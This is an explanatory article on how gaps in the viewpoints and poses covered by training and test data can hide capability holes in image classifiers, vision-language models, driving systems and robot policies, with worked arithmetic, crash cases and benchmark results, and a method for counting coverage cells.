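# Viewpoint and Pose Coverage Gaps as a Model of Hidden Capability Holes

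## Pose, coverage and why an average score can hide a hole

An image-recognition system can name an object correctly in nearly every ordinary photograph and still fail when the object appears at an angle photographers rarely choose. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Strike (with) a Pose* that a widely used system named a school bus correctly from the front but misnamed it when it was overturned.

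That system was a classifier, a program that takes in an image and returns a probability for every label on a fixed list. Its answer is the most probable label. The list had 1,000 labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. During training, a procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers fit the labels that people gave to the example photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest with about 1.28 million of these examples. The training distribution is how often each kind of image comes up in whatever process supplied the examples. If that process yields thousands of upright buses and almost no upside-down ones, a classifier can fit the labels almost perfectly without ever getting an upside-down bus right.

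An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. It takes six numbers to describe, three of them rotations. Yaw turns the bus about a vertical axis, as when it rounds a corner. Pitch tips its nose up or down, as on a hill. Roll tilts it sideways, so 90 degrees of roll lays it on its side and 180 degrees puts it on its roof. The other three numbers are translations, which move the bus left or right, up or down, and nearer or farther. Moving it nearer or farther mostly changes how large it appears in the picture. A viewpoint is the position and direction from which the camera sees an object or scene. Because pose is relative to the camera, walking around a parked bus with a camera changes the bus's pose just as turning the bus would. But moving the camera also changes how the surroundings appear, so tilting it tilts the road in the picture along with the bus, whereas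 a crash tilts only the bus.

### Why photographs cluster on a few angles

People choose their camera angle and tend to choose the same one, so their photos cover those six numbers less evenly than photos taken from random positions would.

The psychologists Palmer, Rosch and Chase showed this in 1981, in experiments that *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) recounts. Participants judged 12 photographs of each familiar object, formed a mental picture of the object on hearing its name, and photographed it themselves. The preferred angle was much the same across these tasks, usually a three-quarter view with several surfaces showing. Other participants named the objects fastest from the preferred views and slowest from the least liked. The psychologists called the preferred angle the canonical view, a term that now covers the angle from which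 people usually see, imagine or photograph an object.

Blanz and colleagues repeated the photography task with computer models that participants could turn freely on a screen, and asked which view they would put in a brochure. The answers fell into a few tight clusters. Most people showed the cow obliquely from the left or right, from slightly above the ground. They picked views of aircraft from above and from below, but nobody picked a view from below for the other objects whose viewing heights the study plotted.

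These habits carry over to the web. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss searched Google Images for twelve kinds of object from the 1981 experiments and sorted the results by view. For eleven of the twelve, the most common view was the canonical one or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, where the most common view was the one people had rated second best. They also noticed that photographs differ from everyday experience. People mostly see dogs from above, but many of the typical dog pictures are taken from the dog's height. Pedestrians see vehicles from the side and drivers see them from behind, but the typical vehicle picture is a three-quarter view. So a web collection is not a fair sample of what a person sees, and there is even less reason to expect it to match what a camera on a car or a robot will record.

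Making a dataset larger does not fix this, because new pictures add new objects much faster than they add new angles. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* that each real object in ImageNet and similar collections usually appears only once. A thousand pictures of giraffes therefore show a thousand different giraffes, mostly from a few conventional angles.

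Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, called the photographers' habit "capture bias". They listed it with three other ways a collection can misrepresent the world: which scenes its makers select, how they label them, and what they include as examples of "not a car". They trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the others, on a measure that rewards ranking pictures with cars above pictures without. All four biases contribute to this drop, so it doesn't measure the effect of missing angles alone. It may also understate their effect. Torralba and Efros note that capture bias could be similar across collections, in which case testing on another collection would not expose an angle that everybody avoids.

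The same paper is better known for a game called Name That Dataset, in which a classifier has to tell which collection a picture came from. Its classifier was right 39% of the time with twelve collections, where guessing gives 8%. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with modern networks and three very large collections and reached 84.7%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that much of the signal comes from the images' original resolution, which leaves traces even after resizing. When they grouped pictures by content instead, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. These results are good reason not to treat high accuracy in the game as proof that the collections show different things. The game is also weak evidence about viewpoint coverage, because collections that closely resemble each other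 may all lack the same angles.

### Coverage is about data, a hole is about behaviour

An evaluator has to divide up the possible inputs before identifying a missing view. An axis is one way inputs can vary, such as pitch or lighting. A cell is a combination of one value from each axis, such as "bus, on its side, at dusk". Training coverage is the share of relevant cells that the training data contain, and test coverage is the share that the evaluation contains. Only relevant cells count because a delivery robot, for example, will never meet most of the cells that someone could write down.

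A coverage gap is a relevant cell or region that the training data lack or barely contain. A capability hole is a region of inputs where a generally capable model fails. Someone with access to the training images could find a gap by counting, but finding a hole requires running the model and checking its answers. A hole is not proof of a gap, since a classifier could misname an overturned bus even if its training data included many of them. Alcorn and colleagues offered two explanations for the failures they found. The training photographs may contain too few uncommon poses, and the networks themselves may be fragile, failing on slight changes to poses that are common in the training data. A nearest-neighbour search gave some support to the first explanation but did not rule out the second.

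Gaps in training coverage do not always do harm. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common design for image classifiers, on pairings of object category and viewpoint withheld from training. When the networks were trained on more of the remaining pairings, with the total number of images fixed, accuracy on the withheld pairings rose substantially, even though each training pairing had fewer images. Every category and every viewpoint still appeared somewhere in training, so this gap was milder than an angle missing for all objects. The effect of a gap also depends on the object's shape. The classifier that failed on the bus did far better across poses with ball-like objects, presumably because a ball looks much the same in any pose.

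For commercial models, it is often impossible to establish how a coverage gap relates to a capability hole. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and in odd rotations, and asked people and models to choose the right name from two. Five image networks averaged 99.6% on the upright objects and 67.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly half the rotated pictures had already fooled another network, which biases the test somewhat against networks, but the best of the five still got only 82% of the rest right. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), got 97.7% of the rotated pictures right, and people with unlimited time got 98.9%.

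The hole found in the image networks was almost absent in Gemini. Gemini's training may have included more rotated objects, or the very objects in the test, which were available online. It may also have helped that Gemini could compare the picture with the two names offered. Ollikka and colleagues raise each of these possibilities but conclude that the documentation is too limited for a firm answer. Any claim about gaps in Gemini's training data based on this score is therefore a guess.

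Networks can also fail where the training data has no gap. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million training images with camera positions and lighting drawn evenly from a known range, so no part of the range was short of examples. They then searched near images that a network had classified correctly, and in over 71% of cases they found a misclassified one, after moving the camera by 1.83% on average. They explain that most images lie close to a true border between categories, so a small error in where the network draws that border is enough to cause a misclassification.

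These networks were not especially strong; they scored between 58% and 82% on new pictures of objects from their training set. The search also found small, scattered pockets of errors rather than a single large region such as "overturned". Still, photographing missing angles could not repair these errors, because no angles were missing.

### The arithmetic of a hidden view

Suppose an evaluator divides the possible views of an object into 36, and a classifier is 98% accurate on 35 of them and 0% accurate on the other. Its average accuracy over views is 35 × 98% ÷ 36, or 95.3%. The model looks decent and only slightly less accurate than others, and the average doesn't show that it fails every time on one view.

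Reported scores are usually kinder still, because a test set does not count views equally. It counts pictures. Each view's accuracy enters the score in proportion to its share of the test pictures:

score = (share of view 1 × accuracy on view 1) + … + (share of view 36 × accuracy on view 36)

With 98% on everything else, the result depends only on how common the failing view is.

| Failing view's share of the test pictures | Reported score |
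|---|---|
| 10% | 88.2% |
| 2.8% (all 36 views equally common) | 95.3% |
| 1% | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 97.9% |
| 0% | 98.0% |

If a view makes up 0.1% of the test pictures, failing on all of them lowers the average score by a tenth of a percentage point. A bigger test set from the same source would not change that. With 50,000 pictures of the object, about 50 would show the failing view, the classifier would get all 50 wrong, and the score would still be 97.9%. To find the failure, someone would have to examine those 50 separately.

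Real test sets are often far too small for even that. The ImageNet contest had 50 validation pictures and 100 test pictures per category from 2011 onward. If one photograph in a thousand shows the failing view, a random set of 50 has a 95% chance of containing no example of it, and a random set of 100 has a 90% chance. When a set contains no example, the failure does not affect the category's score.

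The way the contest's organisers gathered their pictures makes matters worse. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the organisers took the training images from ImageNet, collected more by the same method, through search engines, and split the new images at random into validation and test sets. Human checkers then confirmed that each picture contained the object, regardless of clutter or obstructions. The labels were accurate (the organisers found 5 errors in 1,500 test images), but there was no quota for angles. If photographers seldom take pictures of overturned buses, such pictures will be scarce in both the training and test sets. The two sets then have gaps in the same cells, so we should expect a high score whether or not the hole exists.

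*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The classifier's score is roughly the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall score came mostly from patients already under treatment, even though it is untreated cases that can be fatal.

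X-rays without drains made up a fifth of the positive cases in the test, but the weakness went unnoticed until a radiologist reviewed the errors by eye and labelled the two groups. The classifier more likely failed because it had come to rely on the drain as a sign of the disease than because of a plain coverage gap. Even good test coverage is of little use if the evaluator reports only the overall score.

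The same arithmetic applies to how language models behave. A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way when circumstances call for it, such as admitting an error when it has made one. If we say a model has a disposition, we are predicting how it will behave in untested situations as well as tested ones. Can a disposition that looks reliable in every tested situation be absent in others, as the ability to name a bus is absent when the bus lies on its roof? If so, would the methods that expose the failing views also expose the failing situations?

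## Recorded failures on the road, in image models and in robots

Cars with automated driving features have hit vehicles that stood or moved at unusual angles, so rare views matter outside the laboratory too. It is harder to show that missing training data caused those collisions. When investigators or manufacturers have published a cause, it has been either different or less direct.

### Collisions on the road

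On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning left across the highway. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the speed and keeping the car in its lane.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car's records contain no sign that its software detected the truck, either as a moving vehicle or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake. Its cruise control registered no vehicle ahead during the last 95 seconds before the crash.

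The investigators concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify" a truck crossing the car's path. Its collision warning and automatic braking were for slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. Mobileye, the Israeli company behind the camera-based part of the system, said in a statement that Electrek and The Robot Report published that automatic braking of that generation was for avoiding rear-end collisions, and that from 2018 its own systems would detect vehicles turning across the car's path. The images that investigators recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show whether the software would have recognised the trailer anyway. The crash therefore does not establish that the software could recognise a truck from behind but not from the side.

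The probable cause in the report is mostly human error. The truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver was relying on Autopilot and not watching the road. Each could have seen the other for up to about ten seconds. The investigators also faulted Autopilot's design for letting the car driver disengage for so long. In 37 minutes of use, Autopilot detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

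So Williston is poor evidence of a gap in training data but much better evidence of a gap in testing. In 2007 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began developing tests for automatic braking. It identified eight types of collision between vehicles but could not validate tests for two of them, straight crossing paths and left turns across another car's path. The NTSB notes that these two types are the closest to the Williston crash. After the crash, NHTSA tested both on a track with a Tesla and a Mercedes. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to a crossing vehicle.

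NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed the agency's investigation of 43,781 Teslas, found no defect. That was consistent with the industry's position at the time, since none of the companies NHTSA asked had designed their braking for crossing vehicles. Tesla's manual reserved Autopilot's steering feature for limited-access highways, but the software allowed it at up to 90 mph on this road, which has ordinary junctions where vehicles cross. An evaluator who took the list of relevant cells from the design documents would have left out crossing trucks, which a list based on the roads where people were driving would have included.

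A collision in Taiwan in June 2020 looks more like the overturned school bus from the laboratory. A Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a truck lying on its side across a motorway. News reports said the driver had told police that driver assistance was on. Traffic-camera footage shows the impact, but not whether the software missed the truck, detected it and discounted it, or detected it too late to stop. Photographs seldom show trucks in this pose, but the evidence does not prove that missing training data caused the crash.

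On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The pickup was angled across a turn lane and a traffic lane as a tow truck pulled it backwards. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup, which led the cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

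The error was in forecasting where the pickup would go, not in recognising it. Vehicles normally travel roughly the way they face, but this one was travelling backwards and at an angle, so a forecast that relied on its heading would have put it in the wrong place. The company did not describe this mechanism, but it fits the explanation it gave. It also did not discuss its training data. Backwards-towed vehicles may have been missing from the data, or present but outweighed by the millions of vehicles that drive forwards, or the fault may have been in a part of the software that was not trained on examples.

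The Phoenix collisions have two lessons for anyone testing for rare poses. The first is that an evaluator has to check the output that the car acts on. The software could have scored perfectly on a test that asked it to identify pictures of towed pickups, because the error came later, in the prediction. The second is that cars running identical software make the same mistakes. If one human driver misjudges a strange sight, the next may well judge it correctly, but the second Waymo car had the same software as the first and hit the same pickup. *Ads software error may cause crash* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle recalls, lists 444 affected vehicles. By the time of the recall, the company's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver, and two minor collisions would barely change an average over those miles. Waymo began sending out a corrected version nine days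 after the collisions and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024.

### Image models and turned objects

Laboratory tests show more clearly what failed, because the tester can turn an object and change nothing else. Some studies search for poses that make a network fail. Others measure how well a network performs on unusual poses in general, which gives a better idea of how common the failures are.

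Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 networks on rendered images of objects in unusual orientations. Accuracy was on average 29.5% lower than on the same kinds of objects upright. Architecture, training objective and data augmentation made little difference, but the amount of training data did. The best network, Noisy Student, lost only 14.5%. It was trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, more than 200 times as many as the ImageNet contest supplied.

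The larger collection may have helped partly by filling in the missing angles. Even if odd angles are just as rare in it, its 300 million images contain far more of them. But a larger collection also has more kinds of objects, backgrounds and lighting conditions, and any of these could make a network better at coping with a pose it has hardly seen. Adding more images of every sort cannot separate these explanations. Abbas and Deny also found that changing an object's size along with its rotation made every network do even worse, so testing each change separately may overestimate how well a network handles both together.

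In the same experiments, as Ollikka and colleagues later summarised them, networks did worst when the object was turned 90 degrees from its usual pose, whichever axis it turned about. An evaluator who tested only upright and upside-down objects would therefore have missed the worst failures. Engineers often rotate training photographs to add variety. Networks trained this way coped well when the test picture was rotated like a photograph on a table, but they still did badly when the object turned in depth. This makes sense, because rotating a photograph of a bus never shows the bus's underside.

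Ollikka and colleagues then compared networks with 24 people on 147 of these rendered images, in the experiment described in the previous section. Gemini 1.5 Flash and people with unlimited time named nearly all the rotated objects correctly, but the five image networks did not. The best of the five, SWAG, got 70.1%. It was trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, twelve times as many as Noisy Student's collection held, so more images alone did not solve the problem.

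Concluding that SWAG was worse than Noisy Student would be unfair, though, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that Noisy Student had misnamed. The researchers had run 180 random rotations of each object through Noisy Student and kept one that it named correctly and one that it got wrong, except for six objects that it never got wrong. The second name offered for each picture also came from Noisy Student, and for a picture it had misnamed, that name was its own wrong answer.

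The researchers saw the problem and reported the two groups separately. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated pictures that Noisy Student had named correctly and 54.2%, which is close to guessing, on those it had named incorrectly. People did about equally well on both. So the mistakes of one network carried over to others with different designs and training, but not to people. A picture that one network misclassifies is therefore a good candidate for testing the next, but comparing a network with another is less likely to reveal its errors.

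The objects also floated against an empty background, unlike objects in real scenes. But the five networks were still between 91.1% and 100% correct when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures was not the main difficulty.

The experiment also tested people under time pressure. Half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering coloured pattern followed immediately to interrupt further processing in the brain. Everyone then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

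| | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five image networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The unlimited version was also easier because participants had seen the pictures once before and both names were on the screen from the start. Still, a glimpse is nearly enough for an upright object, while a rotated one takes extra work, and at 40 milliseconds people did about as badly as the networks. The networks pass each image through a fixed series of steps once and cannot spend longer on a hard one.

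The networks' errors differed from those of people who saw the images only briefly. All five networks called a stretcher a matchstick, presumably because of its thin legs, but most people identified it correctly. Most people mistook certain jellyfish for lampshades, but the networks did not. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who get only a glimpse rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. This is best treated as a hypothesis because it comes from looking through examples, not from a controlled test.

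Among the vision-language models, Gemini was the exception. GPT-4o named 84.8% of the rotated objects correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5% and Claude 3 Opus 45.8%. A model could score below 50% because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong. All of these models date from 2024, several generations ago, so their scores are not a guide to current models. But they do show that vision-language models from the same period, all of which scored above 92% on upright objects, could differ by more than 50 points on rotated ones.

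*Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 vision-language models could tell which way an object is turned. The models answered 33,656 multiple-choice questions about 13,652 images, about a third of them real photographs. Some questions were coarse, such as whether a car faces towards or away from the camera, while others required an angle. The best scores were 54.2% on the coarse questions and 45.0% on the angle questions. Models did particularly badly when they had to work out the result of a rotation or whether two objects were facing each other.

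These scores do not continue the 2024 results, because the questions put a box around the object and keep its identity from being the difficulty. A model could name every overturned bus correctly and still fail to say that it was overturned. That failure would hardly matter in a caption for a holiday photograph, but it matters a great deal for a robot about to grasp a cup or a car predicting where a towed pickup will go.

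### A chart of Es that all point up

The clearest recent example of a failure at one orientation involves an eye chart of capital Es, each turned to point left, right, up or down. Eye doctors use it to test people who do not read Latin letters. The patient says which way each E points. Since every symbol has the same shape, only orientation and size can make one harder than another.

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave these charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their chat interfaces. Four charts each had 61 Es pointing the same way, with one chart for each direction. Two more mixed the directions, and a seventh showed ordinary letters to test whether a model would notice that the task no longer applied. Up to three people ran each model in its default "Fast" setting and in a slower "Thinking" setting,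 with and without a written rule for working out the direction. This gave 920 usable trials and 50,420 single-letter judgements.

| Model | All E charts, Fast | All E charts, Thinking | Upward chart, Fast | Upward chart, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

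In Fast mode, Claude got no letters right on the chart of upward Es, but it got every letter right on the downward chart and 99.5% on the leftward one. Its overall score of 76.3% combines excellent results on most of the task with complete failure on one part, and could be mistaken for moderate ability throughout. Gemini failed in more directions. It could read the ordinary rightward chart but scored 11.0% on the leftward one, 1.4% on the downward one and 0% on the upward one.

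The wrong answers also clustered around particular directions. About 80% of Claude's errors in Fast mode were "down", mostly from the upward chart. "Right", the direction of a normal E, made up 73% of Grok's errors in Fast mode and 59% of Gemini's. GPT made few errors in Fast mode, but in Thinking mode 80% of its errors were "up".

Evaluators who don't have the correct answers can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. Wasif and colleagues counted how often a model gave all the letters the same label on charts where they all faced the same way. The figure was 96% to 100% for all four models in Fast mode and 82% to 99% in Thinking mode. Gemini in Fast mode passed this check 96% of the time but labeled only 43% of the letters correctly. A model that calls every upward E a downward E would also pass, so the check can't detect errors that a model makes consistently.

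Comparing the models with each other worked better. Across the eight combinations of model and setting, the share of answers that matched the majority answer was almost the same as the share that was correct (correlation 0.998). But the models being scored also made up the majority, which inflates the match. The method also depends on most of them being right. Here GPT and Grok could usually read the upward chart that Claude and Gemini could not. With rotated objects, where one network's errors carried over to the others, a majority vote could have confirmed the mistake.

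Wasif and colleagues suggest that the failures arise because training images mostly show things in their usual orientation, and a model defaults to the most common one when it is uncertain. That would explain why Grok and Gemini leaned towards "right". It explains Claude's results much less well, because there is no obvious reason why downward Es should be common in training data and upward ones rare. The researchers' explanation for Claude is that an upward E looks like a W and a downward one like an M, and that the model confused these mirror images. It is still unclear why the confusion ran in only one direction.

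Two other results count against a simple gap in Claude's training data. In Fast mode, Claude read 98.7% of the letters on the mixed charts correctly. Unless those charts contain hardly any upward Es, it could read an upward E among other letters but failed when the whole chart pointed up. In an earlier test through the API, with the written rule, Claude had read the same upward chart perfectly. If the chat interface and the API used the same version of the model, its training cannot have lacked what the task required. The chat interface may shrink the image, add hidden instructions or change other settings, and any of these could have exposed a weakness that the API did not.

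Without the written rule, however, Claude scored only 50.1% over all charts through the programming interface, against roughly 80% in the chat interface. The rule raised Claude's score in the programming interface but lowered it by 8 to 9 points in chat. In chat, the rule also lowered Gemini's score, made almost no difference to GPT's and raised Grok's by 25 points in Fast mode. So the failing cell was something like "all letters up, in the chat interface", not just "up". Someone who tested Claude through the programming interface and released it in a chat product would have missed the failure.

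Thinking mode helped where the quick answer was a default. Grok went from 64.1% to 96.6%, but took about 85 seconds instead of 8. People also need extra time for rotated objects, but the comparison is loose because nobody outside the companies can see what the slower setting does. Claude improved by less than 3 points overall, and GPT got slightly worse.

The study used only seven charts, and some combinations had only 42 trials. The operators did not always record which version of a model they were using, and versions could have changed between sessions. In Claude's Thinking mode, two operators running the same test got the same main answer only 60% of the time. The 0% on the upward chart still stands, since in Fast mode different operators reproduced Claude's answers every time. But the result describes particular products in particular weeks, and another version may well read the chart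 correctly.

### Robots whose camera has moved

Knocking a robot's camera can give it an unusual view of an ordinary object. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces the robot's movements. Such models often learn from demonstrations recorded by a camera in a fixed place, and the standard tests leave the camera there. Researchers can learn more about the causes of failures from robot tests than from the road cases or the chat assistants, because they know which views the training demonstrations contained.

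In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot-arm tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. They changed one thing at a time. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different position, rewrote the instruction, altered the lighting or the background, added noise to the image, or rearranged the objects. The new benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The model π0 succeeded on 94.2% of the original tasks, but on 13.8% of those with a moved camera and 6.0% of those with a different starting position. Another model, UniVLA, had a success rate of 95.2% on the original tasks, which fell to 1.8% when the camera was moved.

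The researchers tilted or turned the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moved it up to twice as far from the scene, and shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. They describe these changes as modest, but only some were, such as the tilts and turns. The drop from about 95% to below 30% over this mixture shows that the models depend heavily on the training view, but not that a small change is enough to make them fail.

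Some models held up better because they had a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the test did not move. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded on 56.4% of the tasks when the main camera was moved, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded on 10.4%. In another test, Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, and three models with wrist cameras still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks. Some of the apparent tolerance of new viewpoints is therefore the ability to work without the main camera. This ability is useful in a robot, but it should not count as evidence that the model understands the new view.

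High scores on rewritten instructions were misleading in a similar way. OpenVLA-OFT handled new wording well because its actions depended little on the instruction. On one group of tasks, it did almost as well when the instruction was blank. When researchers asked for the tomato sauce in a scene where training had always called for the alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup. Two changes together also reduced performance more than their separate effects would predict, so testing each axis alone overestimates robustness.

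Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, provide a cleaner test of a small camera movement. They trained π0 in simulation on demonstrations from a single camera position, so the coverage gap is not in doubt. The model succeeded 65.3% of the time from that position and 6.3% after the camera had swung round by 15 degrees, although everything needed for the task was still in the picture.

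They attribute the failure to how the model specifies movements. Its images show the scene from the camera's position, but it has to specify movements relative to the robot's base. If the cup is to the left of the gripper in the image, the direction the robot must move the gripper depends on where the camera is. A model trained with only one camera position can memorise the conversion without learning that it depends on the camera. Once the camera moves, the model may still recognise the cup but reach in the wrong direction. Correct recognition would not have been enough to prevent this failure or the Waymo collisions.

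Li and colleagues also found the effect on a real robot arm. They trained two models on demonstrations from five cameras, then rotated three of the cameras and ran five household tasks, such as wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. Each average below covers 300 attempts.

| Camera rotation | π0 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.7% |
| 5 degrees | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| 10 degrees | 39.3% | 35.7% |
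| 15 degrees | 16.0% | 14.7% |

Success falls steadily as the camera moves farther, and even small movements reduce it. An evaluator who tested only a 5-degree movement would have seen a loss of 10 to 13 points and might have thought it tolerable. The models were still sensitive to camera position even though they were trained with five cameras. A version that estimates the camera's position itself did better but still succeeded only around 30% of the time after a 15-degree rotation.

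Robot models have improved a good deal since 2025, but moved cameras are still among their weakest points. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the model ABot-M0 on the original LIBERO tasks and then tested it on LIBERO-Plus without further training. *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that learns to predict future video along with the robot's actions, and compares it with many others. The table compares some of these results with those from 2025.

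| Model | Source | Original tasks | Moved camera | Different starting position | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | Fei and colleagues | 95.2% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 42.9% |
| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94.2% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| ABot-M0 | Ma and colleagues | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 80.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | *ΔWAM* | 98.5% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 82.2% |
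| π0.5 | *ΔWAM* | 96.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% | 85.7% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 87.8% |

These models all score between 94% and 99% on the original tasks, but between 1.8% and 75.8% when the camera is moved. For ABot-M0, only a different starting position was harder than a moved camera, and it scored about 95% under changed lighting. Ma and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such differences between categories, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. Moving a camera by 75 degrees may simply be a bigger change than dimming a lamp.

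The ΔWAM model's total of 87.8% does not match its category scores. Averaging all seven scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each category, gives about 83%. The same calculation for π0.5 comes within a tenth of a point of its published total, so either ΔWAM's total or one of its category scores is probably wrong. At 83%, ΔWAM would no longer be in first place. The same comparison also includes a rerun of π0 that succeeded on 61.0% of the tasks with a moved camera, compared with 13.8% before. A hole found in one trained model may therefore be absent from another with the same name and design.

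The ΔWAM model's total score on a different benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, hides a weakness with moved cameras. The benchmark makes the same seven kinds of change to tasks for two-armed robots. Of the six models compared, ΔWAM had the highest total, 79.3%, but the lowest score with a moved camera, 19.1%. π0.5 did best with a moved camera, scoring 45.6%, though its total of 58.6% was second from last.

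## Listing the views and counting them in the data

To find a coverage gap before it causes a failure, an evaluator needs to list the views the system will encounter and count how often each appears in the training and test data. The list should start from where the system will be used, not from the design documents, which left out crossing trucks in the Williston case. For a car's camera, the list should cover anything that stands, moves or lies on the roads where people will drive the car.

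### Choosing axes and dividing them into cells

For such a camera, the object's three rotations are obvious axes. Researchers who label photographs usually describe these rotations from the camera's side. Azimuth is the camera's direction around the object, elevation is its angle above or below the object, and in-plane rotation is how far the picture is tilted. Object type, distance and lighting are other likely axes.

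The evaluator then divides each axis into bins. At 15 degrees per bin, azimuth and in-plane rotation, which cover a full circle, have 24 bins each, and elevation, which runs from directly below to directly above, has 12. One object therefore has 24 × 12 × 24 = 6,912 cells. The 1,000 ImageNet categories would need 6.9 million cells, and the contest's 1.28 million training photographs could fill at most 19% of them, even if no two fell in the same cell. Dividing each cell into three light levels would lower that to 6%.

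These cells are also unequal in size, for the same reason that lines of longitude crowd together at the poles. Cameras placed at random would put about seven and a half times as many pictures in a cell just above the horizontal as in a cell next to the pole. A plain count of empty cells therefore exaggerates the gaps near the poles, unless the evaluator weights cells by size or uses patches of equal area. The small cells still matter, because a driver approaching a truck that lies on its side across the road, as in Taiwan, may face its roof, which is a view from the pole.

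The right bin width depends on the system. In tests by Li and colleagues, rotating a robot's cameras by 15 degrees made most attempts fail. A 15-degree bin would be too wide for that robot, because it could hold both views that work and views that fail.

After defining the cells, the evaluator counts the training and test examples in each. If a cell has test examples but no training examples, the score at least reflects how the model performs on it. A cell that is empty in both sets is more dangerous, because a failure there has no effect on the score.

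### Counting pairs instead of full combinations

Software testers have long faced the same explosion of combinations. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, a 2013 paper led by the US standards institute NIST, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues measured how many small combinations of settings a set of tests includes. They reasoned that one or two particular settings are enough to trigger most software faults. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives the example of a failure that occurred only when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A tester who tries every pair of settings will find this failure without trying every full combination.

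Suppose the car's camera has to deal with 6 types of object, 8 headings, 4 postures (upright, on either side, on the roof) and 3 levels of light. There are 6 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 576 full combinations. The number of pairs of values is much smaller:

(6 × 8) + (6 × 4) + (6 × 3) + (8 × 4) + (8 × 3) + (4 × 3) = 158

Each photograph covers six of these pairs. An upright bus heading left at dusk covers "bus, upright", "bus, dusk", "upright, dusk" and three pairs that include the heading. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear at least once in the data:

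CC(t) = combinations of t values present in the data ÷ possible combinations of t values

Here t is 2 for pairs and 3 for triples. Kuhn and colleagues also define a stricter measure, so a percentage is ambiguous unless the measure is named. In their example, four tests on four on-off settings include 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, or 79%. The stricter measure counts only the pairs of settings for which all four combinations of values appear in the tests. Two of the six pairs meet that condition, so the stricter score is 33%.

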